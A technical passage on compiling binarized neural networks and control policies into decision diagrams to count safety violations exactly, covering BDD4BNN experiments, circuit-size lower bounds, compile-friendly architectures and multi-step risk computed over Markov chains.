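For example, a small network might have three hidden neurons that all read the vehicle's three sensors with weights of +1 but have different thresholds. H₁ is true if at least one sensor fires, H₂ if at least two do, and H₃ if all three do. In the output block, brake has the weights +1, +1, +1 and continue has −1, −1, −1, with no biases. Brake and continue have different weights for all three inputs, so D = 3, and the network brakes when at least two hidden neurons are true.

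| Sensors that fire | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | false | false | false | continue | 0.006 |
| one | true | false | false | continue | 0.092 |
| two | true | true | false | brake | 0.398 |
| three | true | true | true | brake | 0.504 |

Three true-or-false neurons have eight combinations of outputs, but only four can occur. For example, H₃ cannot be true while H₁ is false. The output block therefore only needs to be correct for those four. Eliminating the hidden variables leaves the original rule, "at least two sensors fire", with the same four-node diagram and the same violation probability of 0.006 + 0.092 = 0.098.

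BDD4BNN, the program that Zhang and colleagues built, carries out these steps for networks of any shape:

1. It compiles the input region, meaning the set of inputs under study. One kind of region contains every image that differs from a given image in at most r pixels. This is itself a cardinality constraint. For the five-pixel image 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and r = 2, it requires at least three of x₁, x₂, x₃, ¬x₄ and ¬x₅.
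2. For each neuron in the first block, it adds a new variable for the neuron's output and compiles the statement that this variable is true exactly when the neuron's constraint holds. It joins these diagrams with AND, first in pairs and then in larger groups, and restricts them to the input region.
3. It removes the block's input variables by existential quantification, which keeps an output pattern if at least one input in the region produces it. The result is the set of patterns that can reach the next block.
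4. It compiles the next block for those patterns only, joins it to the blocks before it, and removes the variables in between. It repeats this up to the output block.
5. For each class, it compiles the comparisons that the class must win and joins them to the rest. This gives one diagram per class, containing exactly those inputs in the region that the network assigns to that class.
6. It counts the solutions of each diagram.

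Removing the hidden variables does not change the count, because each input fixes the output of every neuron. The final diagrams contain only the network's input variables. Zhang and colleagues count solutions without weights, but the diagrams also support weighted counting, as any BDD does. For a policy, the region would be the set of readings in which a given action is unsafe, and the weighted count for that action would be the violation probability.

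Passing on only the reachable patterns can determine whether compilation succeeds. One network has 100 inputs and a first layer of 50 neurons, which have about 10¹⁵ possible output patterns. Only 5,051 images differ from a given image in at most two pixels, so if the inputs are restricted to those images, at most 5,051 patterns can occur. Zhang and colleagues compiled this case in 0.42 seconds, but without this step the program had not finished after eight hours. For two small networks with unrestricted inputs, nearly every pattern was reachable, so the step only made compilation slower.

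It also matters that the program compiles the constraints directly, without first translating the network into conjunctive normal form, as the compilers in the previous section would require. Zhang and colleagues tried that translation on a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, again for inputs within two pixels of an image. The formula had 717,590 variables and 1.3 million clauses, and they could not turn it into a BDD within eight hours. Direct compilation took 0.79 seconds, and the diagram for the predicted class had 2,994 nodes. They tried to build the BDD from the formula by joining clauses from the bottom up, so the comparison does not show how a search-based compiler such as d4 would do on the same formula.

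### Experiments on handwritten digits

The networks in these experiments are image classifiers, not policies. Zhang and colleagues trained 12 of them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first converted the images to black and white and shrank most of them, in one case to 3 × 3 pixels. The largest network had 784 inputs and four internal blocks with 200 hidden neurons in total. Accuracy ranged from 12%, barely better than guessing among ten digits, to 88%.

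For the eight larger networks, regions were compiled around ten test images, with a limit of eight hours per region. The table gives average times in seconds for five of these networks.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels changed | Up to 4 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 49% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 75% | 0.65 | 653 | out of memory on all ten |
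| 100 | 50, 20 | 71% | 0.14 | 45 | 12,491 (one timed out) |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77% | 2.0 | 1,429 | out of memory on all ten |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88% | 5.5 | 6.6 | 238 |

Across all eight networks, BDD4BNN succeeded on every region with up to four changed pixels, on 75 of 80 regions with five, and on 48 of 80 with six. The network with the most inputs was among the easiest, and those with 100 neurons in a layer were the hardest. Width seems to matter more than depth or the number of inputs, for reasons given in the next section.

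Some of these regions are small enough to make compilation unnecessary. About 4.1 million images differ from a given 100-pixel image in at most four pixels, and a computer could run a network this small on every one of them. Compilation is more useful for the 784-pixel network, where about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ images differ from a given image in at most six pixels, far too many to try one by one. BDD4BNN compiled such a region in four minutes on average. For eight of the ten test images, it established that no change of up to six pixels makes this network misclassify the digit.

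The diagrams also show which wrong labels the network gives and how often. Of the 307,721 images that differ from a particular "1" in at most two pixels, the same network classified 258,705 as 1 and the other 49,016 as 2. For a policy, the corresponding counts would show how many readings lead to each action, which is useful when some wrong actions are much worse than others.

Most safety properties, however, are unlike a region around one image. A rule such as "Do not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead" fixes a few readings and leaves the rest free. Zhang and colleagues also tested regions of this form, with most pixels fixed and a chosen set free. All eight networks compiled with 25 free pixels, which allow about 34 million images. With 30 free pixels, or about a billion images, the 784-pixel network compiled in 41 seconds, but the two networks with 100 first-layer neurons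 ran out of memory on all ten images.

The hardest test leaves every input free and comes closest to measuring how often a policy errs over everything it might observe. The method handled only small networks in this test. A network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took three hours and about 153 million nodes. A network with 64 inputs and only 10 hidden neurons did not finish in eight hours. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues spread the work over 39 parallel workers, which cut the 36-input case to under two minutes, but the 64-input network still timed out.

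Building the diagrams takes most of the time. In one group of cases in the journal version, verification took 1,285 seconds on average. Less than five seconds of that went to counting the solutions of the diagrams, which had about 870,000 nodes.

Zhang and colleagues also compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ, the approximate counter of Baluta and colleagues, set to return counts within a factor of 1.8 of the true value with a 20% chance of failure. BDD4BNN, which counts exactly, was between 5 and 1,340 times faster. For the three networks with 100 inputs, the speed-up shrank as regions grew. With a single layer of 100 hidden neurons, it fell from 416-fold with two changed pixels to 5-fold with four. For the 784-pixel network, it grew from 693-fold to 1,250-fold, so the speed-up on a small region does not reliably predict the speed-up on a larger one.

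The 2021 comparison also found that 26 of NPAQ's 115 estimates lay outside the permitted range, more than its guarantee allows. This was probably because the 2021 paper used a different definition of an error. It counted an altered image as an error if the network's label for it differed from the true digit, whereas NPAQ compares that label with the network's label for the original image. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with NPAQ's definition, all 294 estimates were within 20% of the exact count. The exact method, without parallel workers, was 3 to 2,226 times faster than NPAQ.

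### Other routes to a diagram

Before BDD4BNN, in 2019, Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi compiled such networks exactly into BDDs with a learning procedure that treats the network largely as a black box. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the procedure uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the network's output on one input. An equivalence query checks whether the current diagram agrees with the network on the whole input region, using a satisfiability solver (a program that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true) to look for an input on which they differ. The procedure corrects the diagram after each such input, until none remains and the diagram is exact.

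The weakness of this approach is the number of queries it needs. Learning a diagram with n nodes over m variables takes n equivalence queries, each a hard search problem, and 6n² + n log m membership queries. The test network had 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, and distinguished the digits 0 and 8. For the region within five pixels of a drawing of a smiling face, the learner took about seven hours to find a diagram with 12,297 nodes. The journal version's program compiled the same region in 0.09 seconds by using the network's structure.

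In 2020, Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi used a different method for networks whose inputs and neurons are also two-valued but whose weights can be any real numbers. Because some inputs carry more weight than others, counting inputs is no longer enough to determine a neuron's output, and Shi and colleagues note that compiling such a neuron is NP-hard. The general method they use can need a BDD of about 2^(n/2) nodes for n inputs. If the weights and the threshold are integers, the number of nodes is at most of order n · W, where W is the sum of their absolute values.

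Rounding and scaling turn real weights into integers. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. Multiplying by 100 gives the integers 115, 95, −105 and 52, whose absolute values sum to W = 367. Each further decimal digit makes W about ten times larger. In tests on single neurons with 256 inputs that separated the digits 0 and 1, two digits of precision kept accuracy at 98.6%, and one digit kept it at 97.8%. With five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory. Rounding may change the neuron's decisions, in which case the compiled result is exact only for the rounded neuron.

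Shi and colleagues compile a whole network by connecting the neurons' circuits in the same way as the neurons, then building an SDD for each gate from the bottom up. They applied this to a small convolutional network that distinguished 0 from 1 in images of 16 × 16 pixels with 98.74% accuracy. Its SDD had 5,900 nodes. They did not round the weights, and the diagram is exact for all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, whereas BDD4BNN failed with 64 free inputs. The likely reason is that each neuron in the convolutional network takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, which is nine pixels for a first-layer neuron, while every neuron in the 64-input network takes all 64 inputs.

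An exact answer over all images revealed behavior that test accuracy did not. In one image correctly classified as 0, three white pixels were enough to guarantee that classification, whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues used this to draw images that look like a 1 but that the network classifies as 0.

They also compared two networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 2, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all possible images, the minimum number of pixel changes needed to alter the network's answer was 11.77 for the first and 3.62 for the second. On real test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images are visual noise, so an exact average over them is a poor guide to a network's robustness on handwritten digits.

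*Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) presents a later method, intended to build smaller diagrams for neurons with real weights. It uses ideas from boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak rules into an accurate one. The algorithm grows a diagram from the top, one layer at a time. It picks one variable for the whole layer, splits every node on it, and then merges nodes at which similar fractions of inputs have the output 1. It needs no variable order in advance, which helps because n variables have n! orders and a bad one can make a BDD much larger.

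The size of the resulting diagram depends on the neuron's margin ρ, which is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all inputs, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Tang and colleagues prove a bound of order (n²/ρ⁴) · ln(1/ρ), so a neuron with a large margin has a small diagram. This bound does not help with binarized neurons. For a majority vote among an odd number n of inputs, the closest decision is won by a single vote, so ρ = 1/n and the bound grows like n⁶ ln n, whereas the grid for the same neuron has about n²/4 nodes.

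Construction also takes time at least proportional to 2ⁿ, because the algorithm goes through every possible input of the neuron. This is feasible for the small patches of a convolutional network, the kind of network Tang and colleagues tested. They report smaller final expressions and faster verification than with the earlier method. A path in their diagrams can test the same variable twice, so the diagrams are not decomposable and can't be used directly for counting. Tang and colleagues convert the diagrams into circuits, connect the circuits as Shi and colleagues did, and compile the result into an SDD when a task requires it.

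### When a yes or no is enough

Cardinality constraints are just as useful to solvers that only decide whether a violation exists. A satisfiability solver takes them as clauses. An integer-programming solver, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy linear inequalities, can represent a neuron with output v (0 or 1) and m true literals by the pair

k · v ≤ m ≤ k − 1 + (n − k + 1) · v.

If v = 1, this requires m ≥ k, and if v = 0, it requires m ≤ k − 1. The solver can stop at the first violation without representing all of them, which is why Shi and colleagues call approaches based on satisfiability inherently more scalable than compilation. Running such a solver first makes sense, because if it proves that no violation exists, there is nothing to compile.

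## What limits the size of a compiled policy?

BDD4BNN ran for eight hours on a network with 64 free inputs and only 10 hidden neurons without finishing. A better compiler might succeed on that network, but some functions have no small circuit for any compiler to find.

### Compile time, circuit size and query time

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and the class #P consists of the corresponding counting problems. Model counting is #P-complete, which means that it belongs to #P and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in #P. Few researchers expect such a method to exist, though no one has proved that it cannot. Amarilli and Capelli (2024), in *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory*, point out that approximating the count even very roughly is NP-hard, and remains so when no clause has a negation or more than two literals. The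 vehicle's formula φ has this form if its variables stand for silent sensors instead of firing ones.

#P-hardness concerns the whole route from a formula to a number. Compilation splits that route into three costs: the time to compile, the size of the circuit, and the time for each query. A query on a d-DNNF takes time proportional to the circuit's size, so for some formulas either the circuit must be large or the compiler must be slow, unless all of #P is easy. #P-hardness does not determine which.

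Compilation can be hard because a small circuit takes too long to find or because no small circuit exists. If a policy is perfectly safe, the formula for its violations has no models, and its smallest circuit is the constant 0. To arrive at that circuit, the compiler has to prove that the policy is safe, which can take extremely long. For other formulas, even the smallest circuit is enormous.

### Why small parts can make a large whole

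A neuron that is true when at least 50 of its 100 inputs match has a BDD with 2,550 decision nodes. If a safety property depends on two such neurons being true together, their BDDs must be joined. The standard procedure creates a node for each pair of nodes, one from each diagram, that some input reaches at the same time. In the worst case it creates every pair, up to 2,550², or about 6.5 million nodes.

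The joined diagram is usually smaller than this bound, which is far too high for these two neurons. Both diagrams test the inputs in the same order, so a path is always at the same input in both, and only 85,850 pairs of nodes test the same input. Adding the cases in which one neuron is already certain to be true brings the total to 90,950. If the two neurons have identical weights, the joined diagram has only 2,550 nodes.

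The growth becomes serious with more neurons, because the joined diagram has to keep a running count for each of them. After t inputs, one neuron's count has at most t + 1 possible values, so r neurons have at most (t + 1)^r combinations of counts. If r is the number of neurons in the first layer, these counts and the remaining inputs determine everything that the later layers compute. A BDD for one yes-or-no output of a network with n inputs therefore needs at most

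1^r + 2^r + … + n^r ≤ n^(r+1)

decision nodes, however many layers follow.

This bound raises the number of inputs to a power that grows with the width of the first layer, and it does not depend on depth. That fits the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which width seemed to matter most. The bound explains only the trend, because it is extremely large even for small networks. For 64 binary inputs and 10 neurons in the first layer, it is 64¹¹ = 2⁶⁶, which is more than the 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of input values.

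### Functions with no small circuit

A lower bound, unlike an upper bound, can show that compilation has to fail, because it applies to every circuit of a given kind and so to every compiler that produces such circuits. The known lower bounds do not depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima proved in 1994 that some single neurons with large integer weights have only BDDs of exponential size, whatever the variable order. According to *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014), the result went unnoticed among researchers who encode pseudo-Boolean constraints for satisfiability solvers, probably because different fields have different names for these functions.

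A neuron with large weights can still have a small BDD. Abío and colleagues give the example of 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007, which is the same function as 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5, so it has the same BDD. They also prove that neurons whose weights are all powers of two have BDDs of polynomial size.

Changing to a more succinct form of circuit does not always help either. Suppose n robots must share n jobs, and the variable xᵢⱼ is true if robot i takes job j. An allocation is valid if every robot has exactly one job and every job has exactly one robot. A network can check this with 2n hidden neurons. One neuron for each robot tests that it has at least one job, one for each job tests that it has at most one robot, and the output neuron is true only if all 2n of them are. Each hidden neuron has a diagram with fewer than 2n decision nodes. But the whole network has no small DNNF, the form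 that requires decomposability but not determinism. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) shows that any DNNF for it has size at least 2^Ω(n), which means the size grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The bound also applies to d-DNNFs, SDDs and BDDs, because they are all DNNFs.

The proof uses a method from *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity*, a 2016 paper by Simone Bova and colleagues. A DNNF with s gates yields at most s "rectangles" that together cover all models of the function. A rectangle divides the variables into two groups, each with at least a third of them, and imposes a separate condition on each group. If a rectangle accepts two allocations, it must also accept the first group's values from one combined with the second group's values from the other. Most of these combinations are invalid because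 they leave one robot without a job or give two jobs to another. Each rectangle can therefore contain only a tiny fraction of the n! valid allocations, so covering them all takes more than 10¹⁹ rectangles for 100 robots and 100 jobs.

De Colnet then encodes the same problem in a single neuron with n² inputs. The weight of xᵢⱼ has two binary digits equal to 1, one for the robot and one for the job, and the threshold is the number whose 2n binary digits are all 1. Every valid allocation reaches this threshold exactly, and the bound of 2^Ω(n) also applies to the neuron. With 100 inputs, the largest weight is 524,800.

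This result does not apply to neurons with weights of +1 and −1, because their diagrams are always small. Neurons with small integer weights also have small diagrams, by the size bound of Shi and colleagues. Rounding a neuron's weights can therefore replace a function that has no small circuit with a slightly different one that does.

The robot example also shows that some questions about a function can be answered quickly even when the function can't be compiled compactly. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) studies the closely related condition that no robot has two jobs and no job has two robots. This condition has no small DNNF, but finding the most probable allocation takes polynomial time.

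All these are worst cases. They leave open how often training produces a policy that behaves like one of them.

### Two results from 2026

The robot example is also the subject of a famous problem in algebra. Give xᵢⱼ the weight aᵢⱼ and ¬xᵢⱼ the weight 1. The weighted count of the valid allocations is then the permanent of the matrix A of these weights:

perm(A) = Σ_σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n),

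where σ runs over the n! ways of assigning jobs to robots. For two robots it is a₁₁a₂₂ + a₁₂a₂₁. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the terms. The minus signs make it much easier to compute, and a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent by adding and multiplying. The conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of polynomial families that such circuits can compute, and VNP is a larger class that has the permanent among its hardest members. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) compares the two in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix must have size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's gives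 the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ.

This changes nothing for d-DNNF. Evaluating a d-DNNF uses only additions and multiplications, and Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that the permanent needs exponentially large circuits if subtraction is not allowed. The new proofs also cover circuits that subtract. Subtraction can greatly reduce the number of operations, as it does for the determinant. It can also replace determinism, because the probability of A ∨ B is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) · P(B) if A and B are independent, even though both may be true. VP ≠ VNP rules out any polynomial-size compiled form that uses cancellation to count allocations, as long as a query only adds, subtracts and multiplies weights.

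The new bound is much weaker than the one for d-DNNF. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, it would be about 3 million for n = 1,024, which is only n^2.15. The bound also does not apply to ordinary programs, which can inspect the digits of the weights as well as add and multiply them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that no one knows whether #P functions can be computed in polynomial time.

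In October 2026, however, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. This standard assumption, dating from 1999, held that deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause has a model takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The new algorithm also counts models, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog. For any fixed maximum number of literals per clause, the algorithm runs in time 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)), times a polynomial in the size of the formula.

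Counting can thus now be faster than compiling, at least in theory. Bova and colleagues had proved that some formulas with two literals per clause need DNNFs of size 2^Ω(n). For large enough n, the new algorithm can count the models of such a formula in less time than writing down any DNNF for it would take. The practical effect is likely to be small. For a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97, so even with a hidden constant of 1, the exponent would fall by only 3%.

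### What keeps a circuit small

Low treewidth is one property that helps keep a compiled policy small. A formula can be represented as a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur together in a clause. Treewidth measures how far this graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a chain such as (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄), where fixing one variable in the middle separates the formula into two independent parts. A formula with n variables and treewidth w has a d-DNNF of size at most about n · 2^w. This bound grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the number of variables.

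Low treewidth is sufficient for a small diagram but not necessary. For example, if the rule that at least 50 of 100 sensors must fire is written as clauses without extra variables, every sensor is connected to every other, so the treewidth is 99, the highest possible. The diagram is still small because only the number of firing sensors matters.

The variable order can determine whether a BDD is small enough to build. The function (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (x₂₀ ∧ y₂₀) has a BDD with 40 decision nodes if each xᵢ comes directly before its yᵢ. If all the x variables come first, the diagram has about 2.1 million nodes because it has to record which of them are true. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* that deciding whether a given order can be improved is NP-complete. BDD programs therefore use heuristics such as sifting,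 which swaps neighbouring variables in a finished diagram to look for an order that makes it smaller. The diagram for a single binarized neuron has the same size in every order.

Restricting the inputs also limits the size. A BDD for a region of M inputs, each n bits long, needs at most n · M decision nodes, no matter how complicated the network is. For small M, though, running the network on every input may be just as fast.

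When most of a network's weights are zero, each neuron reads only a few inputs. A diagram then has fewer running counts to keep at once, because a neuron's count matters only between its first input and its last. But a sparse network can still have no small DNNF. In the robot network, each hidden neuron reads only n of the n² inputs and each input feeds only two neurons, but the rows and columns cross everywhere, so fixing a few variables does not split the network into independent parts. The small patches in a convolutional network, such as the one that Shi and colleagues compiled, are easier to separate.

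### Training policies that are easier to compile

These conditions suggest choosing an architecture that suits the compiler, rather than training an ordinary network that may not compile. Researchers have built several kinds of logical networks, mostly to make yes-or-no verification or explanation easier.

In a logic gate network, each neuron is a Boolean gate with two inputs, such as AND or XOR. The connections between gates are random and stay fixed. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 two-input operations, so that gradient descent can adjust it. After training, each gate keeps a single operation. The output gates are divided into one block per class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most true gates.

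Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained logic gate networks as classifiers, not policies, on five tabular data sets, including income and credit data. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. On most of the data sets, even the smallest networks were at least as accurate as the conventional networks in an earlier verification study. A satisfiability solver checked whether two similar people could receive different classifications when the network was confident about one of them. Most of these fairness checks finished within the eight-hour limit, but those for networks trained on credit data with more than 100 gates per layer generally did not.

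With three layers of two-input gates, each output gate depends on at most 2³ = 8 input bits, so a compiler could easily handle any single output gate. The hard part is counting the true gates in each block and comparing the totals. Measurements by Kresse and colleagues are consistent with this. On the income data, enlarging the output layer made verification much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers made little difference. The larger output layer also raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4%, so accuracy and ease of verification are somewhat in conflict. Their solver gave only yes-or-no answers, and they did not count the inputs that violate a property.

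Formula networks are more relevant here because they have been used as policies. Each hidden neuron is an AND or OR of any number of inputs, and a final layer scores each action by summing the real-valued weights of the true formulas. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) trained them to imitate ordinary networks on 26 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving a truck along an icy road, some with more than 10⁴⁴ states. The formula networks had a single hidden layer of 128 to 512 formulas.

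The length of the formulas depended heavily on the inputs. When each input bit stood for one value of one variable, the formulas had 47 or 65 literals on average, depending on the training method. When the inputs were conditions taken from the task description, such as y ≤ 5 or x = y + 1, the averages fell to 6 and 8. The table shows results with these shorter formulas and includes, for each task, the formula network with the best verification result.

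| Policy | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that fail | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network trained on the chosen actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network trained on the action scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Imitating the actions barely reduced performance, while imitating the scores reduced it a lot but led to more proofs of safety. Verification also became much faster. In the two most extreme cases, the time fell from 1,523 to 35 seconds and from 22,528 to 43 seconds.

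Here too, the verifier only decided whether a failure was possible. The failure rates in the table are estimates from runs simulated from 50,000 sampled states. An exact count would have to handle the final layer, which compares weighted sums of up to 512 formulas, with real-valued weights. These comparisons are threshold functions, which can lack a small circuit, so short formulas do not guarantee a small diagram for the policy. Restricting the final layer to small integer weights would remove this obstacle, but the formulas would still share inputs.

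Another approach is to rewrite a finished policy. Chakraborty and colleagues start from a table of the actions permitted in each state, as produced by controller-synthesis and model-checking software. They learn a decision tree from the table, treat each of its conditions as a Boolean variable, and merge the repeated parts as in a BDD to produce a predicate decision diagram. A condition such as "temperature ≤ 19" takes a single node, whereas an ordinary BDD needs at least five nodes to test the number's bits. Predicate decision diagrams were on average 77% smaller than bit-level BDDs, and decision trees were 73% smaller. The diagram permits the same actions as the tree in every state listed in the table, so the rewriting loses no performance.

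Chakraborty and colleagues want to make controllers easier to understand, and they judge the diagrams by their size. Using the diagrams to compute probabilities would require care, because the conditions are not independent. If x is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, then x > 2 has probability 0.4 and x > 0 has probability 0.8. Multiplying along a path with "x > 2" true and "x > 0" false gives 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, although no value of x follows that path. Their method removes impossible paths, but the conditions on the remaining paths still depend on one another, so each node needs a probability conditional on the earlier answers. If the policy already exists as a table, it is simpler to get one exact number by adding up the probabilities of the unsafe rows. Their method also needs a table to start from, and a neural policy over too many states to list doesn't have one.

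## How is the risk over many steps computed?

The vehicle's violation probability of 0.098 covers a single decision, and a trip contains many. If the policy is a table or a simple rule and the environment's transition probabilities are known, the policy and environment together form a Markov chain. The two standard ways to compute the risk are then to solve equations over the chain's states or to unroll the chain into a formula and compute its weighted model count. A neural policy is harder to analyze because its decisions first have to be listed or encoded.

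### Ten steps with the same policy

Suppose the vehicle makes ten decisions with an obstacle ahead, and a single failure to brake counts as a violation. If the sensors' results at each step are independent of all earlier steps, the vehicle gets through one step safely with probability 0.902 and through all ten with probability 0.902¹⁰. The risk is 1 − 0.902¹⁰, or about 0.64.

But a sensor may miss an obstacle because it is broken. If each sensor either works or fails for the whole run, the ten decisions are all the same, and the risk remains 0.098. Sensors may also wear out. Suppose that at each step, a working sensor breaks with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 (for A, B and C) and never recovers. The vehicle then stays safe only if at least two sensors survive all ten steps, which is unlikely.

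| How sensors fail | Risk at the first step | Risk within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at every step | 0.098 | 0.643 |
| For the whole run or not at all | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| At any step, and then permanently | 0.098 | 0.952 |

The model of time therefore matters as much as the policy. The first two models both average 0.98 violations per run, but 64% of runs have at least one violation under the first, while 9.8% of runs have ten each under the second. A test that checks isolated decisions cannot distinguish the two models.

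### Solving equations over the states

Many trips have no fixed number of steps. Suppose that, whenever the vehicle is on the open road, the trip ends safely with probability 0.1, and otherwise an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead. If the vehicle fails to brake, it gets an independent reading at 40 metres, and it crashes only if it fails again. After braking, it steers around the obstacle and is back on the open road. Let x be the probability of an eventual crash from the open road, and y the same probability after a first failure to brake. Then

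x = 0.9 · (0.902x + 0.098y)

y = 0.902x + 0.098.

The solution is x ≈ 0.080 and y ≈ 0.170.

Any finite Markov chain gives such a system, with one unknown per state. Salmani and Derkinderen state the general rule that an unsafe state has the value 1, a state that cannot reach an unsafe state has the value 0, and every other state has the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. The rule for the value 0 is necessary because the vehicle stays where it is once the trip has ended, so averaging would give p = p, which every number satisfies.

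Exact arithmetic gives x = 21609/271609. The model checker Storm can compute such fractions. One of its methods, rational search, finds an approximate solution, rounds it to nearby fractions and checks whether they solve the equations. If not, it tries again with higher precision. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) notes that most tools instead use ordinary floating-point numbers and return an interval, typically 10⁻⁶ wide, because the fractions can become very long in large models. Even implementations of methods designed to give sound intervals can contain programming errors. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) reports that one tool's version for expected rewards never finished on some inputs. For reachability probabilities, the paper provides an implementation with a machine-checked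 proof of correctness that covers the rounding.

A fixed horizon is simpler. If pᵢ is the risk within i steps and the sensors are independent at every step, then p₀ = 0 and

pᵢ₊₁ = 0.098 + 0.902 · pᵢ.

This gives a risk of 0.098 after one round, 0.186 after two, 0.266 after three and 0.643 after ten. For a larger chain, each round multiplies the transition matrix by a list with one number per state. Long horizons therefore take little computation, but the number of states can be a problem. For example, 30 components that each either work or fail give about a billion states.

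### Unrolling the chain into a formula

The second method represents the paths that lead to an unsafe state. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a chain of four states, s, t, u and v, where u is the target. The chain starts in s, where it stays with probability 0.6 and moves to t with probability 0.4. From t it moves to u or v with probability 0.5 each, and from v to u with probability 0.5.

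The formula has one variable, or "coin", for each state and step. If the chain is in state s at step i, the coin sᵢ decides which of the two possible moves it makes. Each step needs its own coin because the chain may return to s and choose differently. The target is reachable within three steps along three paths:

(s₀ ∧ ¬s₁ ∧ t₂) ∨ (¬s₀ ∧ t₁) ∨ (¬s₀ ∧ ¬t₁ ∧ v₂).

Each coin's weight is the probability of the corresponding move, so the weighted count is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.42. If a state has more than two successors, extra states can split the choice into a series of two-way choices.

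This formula is already a d-DNNF, since any two of its paths differ in the outcome of at least one coin. But it has one term for every path, and the number of paths usually grows exponentially with the horizon. Compiling the formula into a BDD merges the parts that paths share.

If the vehicle's sensors fail independently at each step, ten steps need 30 variables, which have about a billion assignments. The diagram has 40 decision nodes because it joins ten copies of the four-node diagram. Wherever one copy ends in braking, the path continues at the top of the next. If the sensors instead fail for the whole run or not at all, every step uses the same three variables, and the ten-step formula reduces to φ, which has four nodes.

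Holtzen and colleagues give a general bound on the size of diagrams that test the coins in order of time. With h steps, m coins per step and |S| states, such a diagram has at most h · 2|S| · m · 2ᵐ nodes. The bound grows only linearly with h, but |S| may be enormous.

### Compiled paths against explicit states

Holtzen and colleagues built Rubicon, a program that automates this method. Its input is a model in the language of PRISM, an older model checker whose language Storm also accepts. Rubicon translates the model into Dice, a programming language with random choices. The Dice program has one function that sets the initial state, one that makes a single step, and one that tests whether the state is a target. A simple policy becomes part of the step function, which the main routine calls h times. Dice then turns each random choice into a Boolean variable, compiles the program into a BDD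 and computes the weighted count.

The main example has n factories whose workers decide every day whether to strike. Each factory has its own probabilities of starting and ending a strike. The goal is to compute the probability that all factories are on strike on the same day within h days.

For a horizon of one day, starting with no strikes, the probability that all n factories are on strike is the product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, where pᵢ is factory i's probability of starting a strike. The BDD tests the factories one after another, using n decision nodes. If any factory is not on strike, the rest don't matter, so all their combinations lead to the same 0 node. An explicit model stores each combination as a separate state. With 15 factories it has 32,768 states, and because each state can lead to every other, its transition matrix has about a billion entries.

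With a horizon of ten days and a time limit of 30 minutes, neither Storm nor PRISM could handle more than 15 factories. Rubicon could handle about ten times as many states, but that is only three or four more factories, because each factory doubles the number of states. When all the factories also depended on the weather, Storm became much slower, while Rubicon was hardly affected.

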